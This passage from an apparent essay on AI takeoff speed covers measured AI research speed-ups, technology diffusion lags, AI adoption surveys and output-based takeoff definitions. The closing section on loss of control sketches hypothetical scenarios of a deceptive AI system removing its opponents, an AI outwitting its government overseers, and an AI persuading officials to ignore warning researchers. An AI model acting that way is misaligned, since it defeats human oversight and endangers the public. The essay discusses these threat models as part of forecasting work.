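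*b* is fixed in the formula, but AI might shrink it. A good enough simulation could replace some experiments, and choosing experiments better could reduce the number of rounds needed. Researchers could also run more experiments at the same time. People who expect a fast takeoff have to believe that these changes can bring *b* close to zero across many fields.

The limit is also softer when the slow work needs people rather than time. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research as a set of tasks, some of which only people can do. As AI takes over the other tasks, the people who used to do them move to the ones that remain. If AI labour is unlimited, research capacity can grow by at most a factor of

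*b*<sup>−1/(1 − *σ*)</sup>

where *b* is now the share of tasks that only people can do, and *σ* measures how well more work on one task makes up for less work on another. If it doesn't help at all, *σ* is 0 and the limit is 1/*b*, the same as in Amdahl's law. For *b* = 0.2 that is 5. With Tadepalli's value for *σ* of 0.61, the limit rises to about 62. But capacity is only an input, and progress grows more slowly than capacity as ideas get harder to find. In Tadepalli's simulations, with computing power and the number of researchers both fixed, AI progress kept accelerating by itself in 49% of cases.

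Reassigning people helps much less when the slow part is waiting for something to happen. A hundred extra chemists can test more batteries, but each battery still takes just as long to age.

### Measured speed-ups in AI research

The most detailed measurements now come from AI research. Between August and October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as before, so the company made about two years of progress in one calendar year. The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving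 Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and that it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. One explanation METR considers is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to such tests less than its rivals do.

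Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. They would also have measured a smaller speed-up from released models alone. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a speed-up of 1.7 due to AI alone, since 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is about 0.7. This surprised them because even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. In one of their new calculations, they also assume that the speed-up due to AI was only 1.2 in May. If so, AI's contribution more than tripled in about six months, from an extra 0.2 years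 of progress per year to an extra 0.7.

AI capabilities depend on both the computing power used in training and the quality of the algorithms, and researchers mainly improve the algorithms. To double overall progress, they therefore have to more than double the pace of their own work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The figure is 3 if algorithms used to provide half of the growth in capabilities, and 2.5 if they provided two thirds. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

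Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

If we treat this as a case of Amdahl's law, with *k* = 10 and an overall speed-up of 2, *b* is about 0.44. So even in software, AI research behaves as if nearly half of it can't be sped up, mainly because computing power is limited.

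Code shows a similar gap between effort and results. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were contributing eight times as many lines a day as before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026) calculated the gain in research output on the assumptions that the new lines were as good as the old ones and that coding used to take half of a researcher's time. Under a standard economic model, output would be multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Amdahl's law assumes that each project needs the same mix of work as before, so it would cap the gain at a factor of 2 for everything, including code. An eightfold increase in useful code would therefore mean that researchers had moved to projects that need more of it.

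People also report that AI increases the speed of their work more than its value. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said they worked three times as fast with AI tools, while median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) argues that a doubling driven by more labour rules out the strongest claims that computing power would hold research back, but doesn't rule out a shortage of computing power later, which Davidson always considered more plausible.

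### From software to batteries and medicine

The speed-up at Anthropic may not carry over to other fields. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compares public records from many areas up to August 2026. Disclosures of security flaws rose most sharply. The developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by 5 August 2026, about eleven times the yearly rate. Mathematics had probably accelerated, though the records predate OpenAI's October release. But Stockfish, a chess program, kept improving at its usual rate of about 50 rating points a year, and METR saw no clear acceleration in any of the seven optimisation problems it tracked.

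METR offers several possible explanations. People may be spending far more on finding security flaws, or AI may be better suited to finding them. Companies may also be keeping some discoveries secret, which is especially likely for improvements to AI itself. That last possibility makes the flat results hard to interpret.

Academic papers don't show a general acceleration either. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found that the number of papers had grown fastest in AI. Papers did not seem to contain more results than before, as measured by the number of figures, tables or theorems.

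In software, a researcher can often run an experiment in hours and have a computer score it. A battery developer may have to charge and discharge a cell for months to learn how long it lasts, and a drug developer has to wait to see what happens to patients. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, six of them in clinical trials. If AI did everything else instantly but the trials still took six years, development would be only about 1.7 times as fast. Regulators could raise that limit by accepting shorter trials, and AI could raise it by picking drugs that fail less often, but better software wouldn't automatically bring about either change.

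AI research running at twice its old pace is compatible with all of Cotra's paths. Progress in physical technology could help tell them apart, because if takeoff is slow, it should speed up before AI can do all of science. If AI gets close to doing all of science and batteries are still improving at the old rate, the slow path becomes less likely, but the fast path and no takeoff both remain possible.

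### Averages and the old pace

Cotra's measure averages over several fields, and the result can depend heavily on the type of average. If one of ten fields becomes 91 times as fast while the other nine stay the same, the mean speedup is ten, which sounds like a century of progress in a decade, but the median is one. A product that needs equal amounts of work from all ten fields, one after another, would arrive only 1.1 times as fast, which is what Amdahl's law gives for *b* = 0.9. A spacecraft is closer to this last case, since an excellent computer doesn't make up for a poor engine.

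Averages also leave out progress that can't be expressed as a number. METR points out that physicists, chemists and biologists mostly judge one another's work qualitatively. Single-number measures tend to exist where results are easy to check, and AI often does well at such problems, so measured speed-ups could be too high for science as a whole. But results in chess programs and optimisation software are also easy to check, and progress there had not accelerated, so the bias may be smaller than it seems.

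The tempo of progress also depends on which period counts as the "old pace". Epoch AI, the research group behind the original capabilities index, found that the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. METR's comparison period for Anthropic starts in March 2024, so almost all of it falls after that acceleration. Compared with the pace before April 2024, the speed-up would be about 1.9 × 1.9, or 3.6. This figure is rough because the two versions of the index cover different models. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), an earlier METR study, used 2018 to 2024 as its baseline. A speed-up of three then meant a year of progress, at the average pace of those years, every four months.

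A longer baseline evens out such jumps. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that people who reason from broad trends see a very stable rate of progress over the last 100 years and expect it to continue. But industries such as chipmaking needed more and more researchers to keep progressing at the same speed. If the "old pace" meant the pace a fixed number of researchers could have kept up, it would be slower, and the measured speed-up would be larger.

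For existing technologies, past prices provide a baseline for measuring a speed-up. METR plots price series from a database of 66 technologies. The series all end in 2013, so they show the pace before modern AI. If the price of some component used to fall by 10% a year, a speed-up of ten would mean a fall of about 65% in one year. Cotra's markers for the fast path have no such baseline. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so "centuries at human rates" is a guess about how long people would have taken alone. If they would have needed only 50 years, achieving it on the same date would represent a much smaller speed-up.

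### A century in a decade

The summary of an 80,000 Hours interview, *Will MacAskill on AI causing a “century in a decade”*, lists some of what would have happened if the twentieth century had been compressed into ten years. The list includes scientific ideas such as quantum mechanics, game theory and the Big Bang, inventions such as the internet, birth control and nuclear weapons, and political and cultural changes such as communism's rise and fall, postmodernism and third-wave feminism. Faster research could plausibly have produced some of these sooner, but not all of them. A larger research staff might have discovered quantum mechanics earlier, but third-wave feminism came largely from women who had grown up with the results of the second wave, and growing up would still have taken them about twenty years.

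MacAskill and Moorhouse worry most about decisions, because technology could speed up a great deal while human institutions and judgement stayed at much the same speed, and some choices would be hard to reverse. The United States took about three years to get from the start of the Manhattan Project to the bombing of Hiroshima. At ten times the speed, that would take less than four months, and a president would face 40 years of new technology in one four-year term. MacAskill compares this to a medieval king who suddenly has to replace bows and arrows with nuclear weapons to deal with an enemy he has never heard of.

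Decision-makers could also use AI to think faster. But Sandberg (2018) warned of growing gaps in speed between computers and the people who are supposed to control them or set their goals, and governments that rely partly on computers would contain such gaps.

A century of technical progress could therefore bring much less than a century of social change, and most inventions also take years to come into common use. Occasionally, a century of progress could bring more social change than that. Nuclear weapons, for example, changed international politics within weeks of their first use, because a few people could decide to use them and nobody else had to adopt anything.

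## The delay between invention and widespread use

Nuclear power, unlike nuclear weapons, took decades to matter. Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction in 1942. The plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, began to generate commercial electricity in 1958. About forty years later, more than a hundred reactors supplied about 20% of American electricity. *Time for a Change* (Grubler 1997) uses this case to show that innovation, the step of turning an invention into a usable product, comes between invention and diffusion. The distinction goes back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter. People often also have to change workplaces, laws and habits before a technology makes much difference.

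A measure that counts new technologies includes nuclear power in 1942, or in 1958 if it counts products. A measure of social change records most of nuclear power's impact in the 1970s or later. If many inventions have not yet reached their users, technological change in a given year can look fast on the first measure and slow on the second.

Many inventions never succeed. Sparks from wood-burning locomotives set fire to American forests and towns, and nineteenth-century inventors registered more than a thousand patents on devices to stop them. None of these devices solved the problem, which ended when railways replaced steam engines with diesel and electric ones. An unweighted patent count would still include them all. Even successful inventions take time to reach the market. Grubler cites an analysis of several hundred major innovations, which found that the first product typically came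 15 to 40 years after the invention.

### The S-curve

Once a product exists, the number of users usually grows slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining non-users run out. Plotted against time, this looks like a stretched letter S. The standard equation for it is the logistic curve:

*Y* = *k* / (1 + *e*<sup>−*b*(*t* − *t*<sub>m</sub>)</sup>)

Here *Y* is the amount in use in year *t*, *k* is the level at which growth stops, *t*<sub>m</sub> is the year in which use reaches half of *k*, and *b* sets the steepness. Since *b* is hard to picture, Grubler reports the time it takes to get from 10% to 90% of *k*. The exponential term is 9 at the first point and 1/9 at the second, so this time is

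Δ*t* = ln 81 / *b* ≈ 4.4 / *b*

American canals fit the curve well. The network levelled off at about 4,000 miles, reached half that length in 1835, and took 31 years to grow from 10% to 90% of it (Δ*t*). With *b* at about 0.14, the network doubled roughly every five years early on. Growing from 1% to 50% takes about as long as growing from 10% to 90%, so a technology with 1% of its eventual users can seem to be making little progress when it is only about one Δ*t* from the halfway point.

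The curve is hard to use for forecasts because *k*, the final level, becomes clear only near the end of growth. According to the equation, the United States had nearly 800 miles of canal in 1825. Nobody could have known then whether this was 20% of the final network or 2%.

The curve also leaves out how much each adopter uses the technology. A house with one electric lamp counts the same as a house with an electric cooker, heater and washing machine. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that the spread of technologies doesn't follow a logistic curve once the data include intensity of use.

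### How long adoption has taken

Grubler's American examples vary a lot:

| Change | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|
| Cars replace horses | 12 |
| Catalytic converters spread through the car fleet | 12 |
| Canals | 31 |
| Railways | 55 |
| Surfaced roads | 64 |
| Average of 265 technological, economic and social changes | 41 |

Larger systems tend to take longer to spread, but not in proportion to their size. The railway network was about ten times as long as the canal network and the road network about a hundred times as long, yet roads took only twice as much time to spread as canals. The number of other things that have to change seems to matter more. Grubler expects an improvement to an existing product to spread fastest and a whole family of technologies, with its own institutions, to spread slowest. The move of American workers from farms to factories and then to services took some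 200 years.

Cars could replace horses quickly because both last about 10 to 12 years, so an owner whose horse was worn out could buy a car instead. That replacement was complete in the 1930s. Commuter suburbs, which changed daily life far more, mostly came later and depended on roads, filling stations and oil refineries.

Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, measured an earlier part of the process, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a particular country. They had data on 15 technologies in 166 countries, but usually no record of the year of arrival, so they inferred it from the shape of each country's usage curve, which is steep soon after a technology arrives and flattens later. From the tonnage of steam and motor ships, for example, they estimated that the United States adopted them in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and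 Nigeria in 1959. The method gave plausible and precise estimates for about two thirds of the country-technology pairs.

The average lag was 47 years and the median 35. The average was 45 years in the version that Comin and Hobijn published in 2010. Lags shrank by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. This trend was about as steep before 1950 as after, so computers and post-war globalisation can't have started it.

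Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the work to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. Some of their results are below.

| Technology | Start of the clock | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954, silicon cell at Bell Labs | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
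| Electric cars | 1973, General Motors prototype | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009, commercial launch in Norway | 2 |

Much of the apparent speedup in adoption, to a lag of only two years for 4G, comes from how the lags are measured. Fink and colleagues count from a laboratory device for solar power but from a commercial launch for 4G, which leaves out 4G's years of development. They also measure 4G by how many people live within reach of a signal, whether or not those people own a phone that can use it. Because the mobile data end in 2023, no country can show a lag of more than 14 years for 4G, whereas the lag for ships can be well over a century.

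Lags have probably become shorter, since the trend is visible among old technologies too. But Grubler, measuring the time from 10% to 90% adoption, concluded that individual technologies were spreading no faster than they used to. Both findings can be true, because a new technology may now reach a country sooner but take just as long to spread through it. Grubler also noted that many more technologies are in use than before, so total change can rise even if each one spreads at the old speed.

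### Electric motors in factories

The delay continues after a technology is adopted. In American factories, the main benefits of electricity came only after owners had installed most of the motors and rebuilt the factories around them.

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes the system that electric motors had to replace. A steam engine or water wheel turned long steel shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts ran from the shafts down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only one machine was in use, and a breakdown could stop the entire factory.

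Electric motors probably first drove factory machines in 1883. For years, owners replaced the steam engine with a motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Later factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. Eventually each machine got its own motor, which made the shafts unnecessary.

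David and Wright explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) why removing the heavy overhead shafts mattered so much. Factories could be lighter, single-story buildings, with machines placed in the order in which materials needed them. Engineers could also alter one department without shutting down the rest. Electricity supplied just over half of the power for factory machinery in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. In Devine's figures, output per hour of work rose by 12% between 1909 and 1919 and by 72% over the following decade, a surge that started about 36 years after the first motor.

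Owners waited to electrify because their old factories still worked, and scrapping them would have cost more than it saved. Electricity from large power stations became much cheaper only after about 1914. David and Wright attribute the surge in productivity partly to the electric motor and partly to the end of mass immigration from Europe, which made labour expensive and gave employers a reason to use it better. Damron found in *Gains from factory electrification* that manufacturers in North Carolina who electrified did increase their productivity compared with those who didn't.

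*Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth* (Edquist and Henrekson, 2006) found a long lag between invention and faster productivity growth for steam power and computing, as with electricity.

### Ten times as many inventions

Because new technologies take time to spread, the number of inventions can rise years before social change speeds up. Suppose inventors produce 10 important technologies a year, and each takes 20 years to enter daily life. Then, in year 0, AI raises the number to 100 a year.

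If the lag stays at 20 years, all the technologies that enter daily life before year 20 were invented before the jump, so they arrive at the old rate of 10 a year. By year 20, inventors have produced 2,000 new technologies that almost nobody uses. The count measure shows a tenfold acceleration from the first year, while an impact measure that follows new technologies in daily life shows no acceleration until year 20, when the full tenfold increase appears at once.

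If everything invented from year 0 onwards takes only 5 years to spread, the new technologies start to reach widespread use in year 5, while older ones are still spreading.

| Period | Inventions per year | Entering daily life per year, 20-year lag | Entering daily life per year, 5-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before year 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Years 0 to 5 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Years 5 to 20 | 100 | 10 | 110 |
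| After year 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With the shorter lag, people have adopted 1,700 technologies by year 20 instead of 200, even though the number of inventions is the same in both cases.

If the lag between invention and adoption shrinks, social change can speed up even when the pace of invention stays constant. On Comin and Hobijn's trend, two technologies invented ten years apart arrive in an average country only 5.7 years apart, so new technologies arrive about 1.75 times as fast as inventors produce them.

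Real lags vary, so the first case understates how much would change early on. If a tenth of all inventions took one year to spread and the rest took 20, the number entering daily life would nearly double in year 1, from 10 to 19. But the same managers, regulators and customers would have to deal with ten times as many new things, which could make the lag longer. If they could absorb only 10 a year, the number entering daily life would stay at 10 and the backlog would grow by 90 every year.

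### Speed limits for AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the lag to stay long. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will transform the economy and society over decades. They present this as their median expectation and don't attach probabilities to it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so calling AI normal doesn't imply that it is unimportant.

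Their account has much the same steps as Grubler's, from new AI methods to products to decisions to use them. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises the last step as changes to processes, organisational structures, laws and norms. They think each step has its own speed limit, so faster progress in AI methods would not automatically speed up the rest.

Safety is one limit on how quickly AI is adopted. Where a mistake can kill someone, an organisation needs to know that a system is reliable, and a high test score doesn't establish that. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact, but grants that it spreads slowly in such fields and that organisations constrain it. AI can also be used heavily without replacing workers. According to the magazine Prospect, the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs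 55% more radiologists than when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training them.

Another limit is that AI may have to learn on the job. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 debate with Cotra, Narayanan argued that an AI system learns to handle unusual cases largely by doing real tasks inside real organisations. Developers have to wait for those cases to come up, and customers may not want the system to practise on them. The problem is worse when mistakes are expensive. A research assistant's poor report wastes some of the reader's time, while a shopping agent's mistake spends the user's money.

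Organisations also change slowly. Narayanan pointed out that a job is a bundle of tasks, so when AI takes over some of them, the job shifts towards the ones AI can't do yet. He expects that companies will eventually need AI to compete, just as they now need the internet, but he thinks this will happen gradually.

Cotra first replied that AI might learn most of what it needs before it reaches customers. Training on games, code and simulated environments could carry over to messier work. If it did, Cotra suggested, an AI lawyer might need 10,000 examples of long real-world tasks instead of 10 million. At a fixed rate, that would cut ten years of data collection to about four days. Narayanan agreed that this would count against his view. He said that an agent reliable enough to plan a wedding would be "super convincing" evidence, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell.

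Narayanan and Cotra also disagreed about why AI systems were unreliable. Narayanan saw reliability as separate from capability and thought it would probably take a long time to improve. Cotra thought AI mainly lacked a few abilities, such as noticing and correcting its own mistakes, and that once it had them, its reliability could improve in many fields at once, without years of practice in each.

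Cotra argued that competition could force slow organisations to hand over decisions to AI. If all of a company's rivals let AI set their strategy, its human chief executive might be in charge in name only. The history of factories gives this some support, because a company that builds from scratch has no old shafts and belts to protect. Companies designed around AI could grow while older ones were still reorganising. They would still need time to win customers, though, and public hospitals and courts face little competition.

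Cotra's strongest argument holds even if the lag is long. Cotra was asking when AI would first have explosive consequences anywhere, which could take only one adopter, while Narayanan was asking how long it would take to reach every job, which depends on the most cautious adopters. Regulations and customers' preferences slow helpful uses much more than criminal ones. Narayanan replied that dangers such as engineered pandemics exist without AI, and that it is unclear how much AI adds to them.

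AI companies could also be their own first adopters. Cotra worried that they would use AI mainly to speed up AI research and put little effort into products for anyone else, so people outside would see few effects until very late. Narayanan thought this unlikely because AI would have to learn so much from its users. METR's estimate that Anthropic's research was moving about twice as fast by October 2026 fits Cotra's worry better, at least for AI research. In 2025 Narayanan had said that he would substantially change his views if AI companies began to trust AI with broad authority, including procurement and large sums of money. A doubling of research speed doesn't meet that condition, since people could still be making all the important decisions.

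### AI at work in 2025 and 2026

Surveys of AI use give very different impressions depending on the question. In February 2026, the polling company Gallup asked 23,717 American employees how often they used AI in their jobs. Half used it at least occasionally and 28% used it daily or weekly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. TechDefused's *Half of American workers now use AI on the job, Gallup finds* reports that 13% used it every day. A month later, a U.S. Census Bureau survey found that 55% of workers had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks, such as writing or coding, according to the bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026).

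Gallup's figure for any use of AI at work was 21% in the second quarter of 2023. If everyone eventually uses AI at work, a rise from 21% to 50% in under three years implies a Δ*t* of about nine years, which is faster than cars replaced horses. If only 70% ever do, Δ*t* is about seven years.

Regular use is spreading more slowly. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run a quarterly survey that asks workers whether they used generative AI for work in the past week. The writer Dror Poleg, who charts the results, puts the share at nearly four in ten in the second quarter of 2026, up from roughly three in ten in late 2024. Assuming again that everyone eventually joins in, those rounded figures imply a Δ*t* of about 15 to 20 years.

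The same survey also covers how much time AI saves. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows that AI saved 1.6% of all work hours in the first quarter of 2025 and 2.2% a year later. In a 40-hour week, that is 39 minutes rising to 52, averaged over users and non-users. Since fewer than half of workers use AI in a given week, those who do must save about two hours each on average. The Census Bureau's results are in the same range. Among people who had used AI at work in the past week, a quarter said it saved them less than an hour and 31% said one to two hours. If the share of all work hours saved kept growing by a third every year, it would reach 10% in about 2031. These figures are based on workers' own guesses, and an employee who finishes early may not do any more work.

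Employers reported much lower use in 2025. The Census Bureau asks firms whether they used AI in "producing goods and services" in the past two weeks. In November 2025, The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* weighted firms' answers by number of employees and estimated that 11% of Americans were using AI at work. That figure had recently fallen by a percentage point, and use had fallen sharply at the largest firms. Part of the gap between this figure and Gallup's probably comes from the question's wording, because a manager may not think that an employee who drafts emails with a chatbot is using AI to produce goods or services.

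There is very little data on whether employers have reorganised work around AI. In the Gallup poll, 21% said that AI is transforming how work gets done, but people could hold that opinion because of one new tool or a completely redesigned department.

| What people report | Latest figure | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Any use of AI at work | 50–55%, early 2026 | A short lag |
| Use for work in the past week | Nearly 40%, spring 2026 | A short lag, but less clearly |
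| Daily use | 13%, early 2026 | A long lag |
| Share of work hours saved | 2.2%, early 2026 | A long lag |
| Firms' use in production, weighted by employment | 11%, late 2025 | A long lag, though the figure is old |
| AI is transforming how work gets done | 21%, early 2026 | Neither, without evidence of what changed |

So people have taken up AI much faster than they have changed their work to suit it, as they did with the electric motor in its early decades. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point in a later guide to their essay. According to daily.dev's summary, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, people can get access to AI tools instantly, but meaningful integration still takes time. AI differs from the motor in that developers can improve a system people already use without anyone installing new equipment. Some people who now save an hour a week could save much more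 after the next update, with no change in the number of users.

None of these surveys could detect the uses of AI that worry Cotra most. Criminals don't report how they use it, and small groups barely affect national averages. An AI company with 5,000 employees could reorganise all its work around AI, but its employees would make up only about 0.003% of the American workforce.

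## Economic output as a measure of takeoff

To measure how much more the world produces because of AI, economists look at gross world product, or world output, the total value of goods and services produced worldwide in a year. Surveys can show how many people use AI, but not this effect on production. In 2018 Paul Christiano defined takeoff speed in terms of world output, and many forecasters adopted his definition. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins, and fast if no four-year doubling has finished by then.

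Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year on average, and output that doubles in one year grows by 100%. World output now grows by roughly 3% a year and takes more than 20 years to double. So even in a "slow" takeoff, the world economy would grow faster than it ever has.

Christiano added that an eight-year doubling (annual growth of about 9%) should likewise come before a two-year one (about 41%). The definition concerns how abruptly growth accelerates and sets no length for the takeoff as a whole. Takeoff would be slow if growth rose to 19% and stayed there for fifty years before reaching 100%, and also if the one-year doubling began the day after the four-year doubling ended.

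Christiano chose output because he considered it a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military ones. He also thought somewhat weaker AI would arrive first and be useful enough to raise growth to perhaps 50% a year, probably years before stronger AI raised it to 100%.

### Precedents

The test also works for slower economies, by comparing a doubling in *n* years with an earlier doubling in 4*n* years. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applies it to all of economic history, using estimates of world output mostly from the economist J. Bradford DeLong. Only two doublings seem to have been as abrupt as a fast takeoff. Output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, when farming began, and had probably never doubled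 within 24,000 years before that. At the growth rate just before 10,000 BC, a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years.

The Industrial Revolution doesn't qualify as a fast takeoff. Growth sped up enormously, but each doubling of output took at least a quarter as long as some earlier doubling. The period after 1300 comes close, because output doubled in 300 years and had not doubled in the previous 1,200. But output had doubled once within the 1,200 years that ended in 1200, and it fell between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth was probably recovery.

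Estimates of economic output around 4000 BC are so far apart in time that a short burst of growth could be missing from them. The data for the last 5,000 years are better, and they show no such burst. This is evidence against a fast takeoff if AI is comparable to steam power, but much weaker evidence if AI changes the economy as deeply as farming did.

### Two smooth curves with different labels

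The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* explains why a fast takeoff, on Christiano's definition, doesn't have to be the sudden jump people often imagine. If one part of the economy runs on AI and the other doesn't, the AI part can grow smoothly for years and still be too small to affect the total much until just before it overtakes the rest.

A simple model shows where the line between slow and fast falls. Human output stays at 1, and AI output, *A*, multiplies by *g* every year. Total output is then 1 + *A*, and it doubles over the coming year once

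1 + *gA* = 2(1 + *A*), or *A* = 1/(*g* − 2)

If *g* is 3, for example, the first one-year doubling starts when AI produces as much as people do, and total output goes from 2 to 4. If *g* is 2 or less, total output never doubles in a single year.

Four years before that point, AI output was smaller by a factor of *g*<sup>4</sup>, so total output was 1 + *A*/*g*<sup>4</sup>. Takeoff is slow if output at least doubled in between. Substituting 1/(*g* − 2) for *A* turns this condition into

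3 − *g* ≥ 2/*g*<sup>4</sup>

The two sides are equal at *g* ≈ 2.97. Takeoff is slow below this value and fast above it. The table compares an economy below the threshold with one above it.

| Time | Output if *g* = 2.9 | Output if *g* = 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years before the first one-year doubling | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| 3 years before | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| 2 years before | 1.13 | 1.09 |
| 1 year before | 1.38 | 1.29 |
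| Start of the first one-year doubling | 2.11 | 1.91 |
| End of the first one-year doubling | 4.22 | 3.82 |
| Increase over the four years before the start | 2.08 times | 1.89 times |
| Christiano's label | Slow | Fast |

Both curves rise without a jump, and people living through them would hardly notice a difference. In the four years before the doubling, growth is 3%, 8%, 22% and 53% in the slow case, and 2%, 6%, 18% and 48% in the fast case. In both cases, a government that waited for growth above 10% before acting would have about one year left before the doubling.

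In his reply to the post, Christiano said that the line between slow and fast takeoff is near a tripling of AI output each year, and that growth in human output also helps to complete the four-year doubling. If human output grows by 3% a year in the model, the line moves to about a 3.2-fold increase in AI output each year. Christiano gave fast takeoff a 30% chance when he proposed the definition. In the reply he raised this to 40–50%, but almost all of the increase was for paths close to the line. His estimate for a very abrupt takeoff had fallen below 10%.

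The model assumes that the output of AI and people adds together. Christiano expects them to produce more by working together, for example because AI does short tasks while people handle long projects. He gives perhaps a 30% chance that this alone would make takeoff clearly slow. Chips and data centres also take time to build, which slows the rise of AI output. Takeoff could instead be faster, because most AI systems might work on AI research, where few people work. Progress could then speed up once AI does the work of millions of people, long before it does the work of billions.

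Whether a takeoff counts as fast or slow can depend on how AI research is valued. Research done inside a company has no market price, so somebody has to decide what it is worth. Christiano thinks it fairly likely that takeoff will be fast under some ways of valuing that research and slow under others.

### Loss of control before growth

Daniel Kokotajlo, who was also the contact author for the AI Impacts search, thinks forecasters rely too much on economic output. *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that they should care most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. The argument is mainly about world output, although gross domestic product (GDP) measures the output of one country. More capable AI could cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but the two might require different abilities and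 follow them after different delays, so there is no particular reason to expect them at the same time.

The point of no return could come before AI speeds up the whole economy, partly because of cost. To speed up the economy, AI has to do a great many jobs more cheaply than people, but a political faction might pay a million dollars a day for one very clever AI adviser. Power can also change hands faster than new products can be tested, manufactured and sold. Hernán Cortés, for example, conquered Mexico in two years. An AI system with harmful goals might only have to persuade officials to ignore the few researchers who warn about it. If rival governments kept their best AI secret, it could transform the balance of power without adding much to output.

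Kokotajlo also points to European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output did not clearly pick up until around 1850. Kokotajlo doesn't want to rely heavily on the analogy. It is good evidence that power can shift without faster growth, but these conquests took about two centuries, so it offers little support for a sudden loss of control.

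In one of his scenarios, companies need several years to put new AI into use, so growth stays near 3%. Everyone can still see that AI is improving rapidly. Many systems compete, some fail in alarming ways, and the public is frightened. Then a deceptive AI system removes its opponents, and growth rises from 3% to 300% only afterwards. This takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition, although people had years of warning.

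In another scenario, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The system outwits the people in charge soon afterwards. Because the AI is expensive to run, the economy changes gradually, and output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition, although hardly anyone saw the decisive event coming.

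Kokotajlo would instead define the speed of takeoff by five conditions. The more of them that hold before the point of no return, the slower the takeoff. The conditions are smaller failures that people can learn from, a variety of AI systems, widespread concern about the risks, many projects at a similar level, and a world that is already changing in strange ways. He admits that this definition is imprecise, but prefers it to a precise definition of the wrong thing.

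One argument for using economic output, which Kokotajlo discusses, is that it is concrete and easy to measure, whereas forecasters who bet on whether the world has become strange may never agree on who won. There are also many more ways for AI to be useful than to seize control, so one might expect some extra growth before AI takes control. Kokotajlo answers that faster growth might require AI to automate something like 30% of people's tasks, and that by then it might also have the skills to cause a point of no return.

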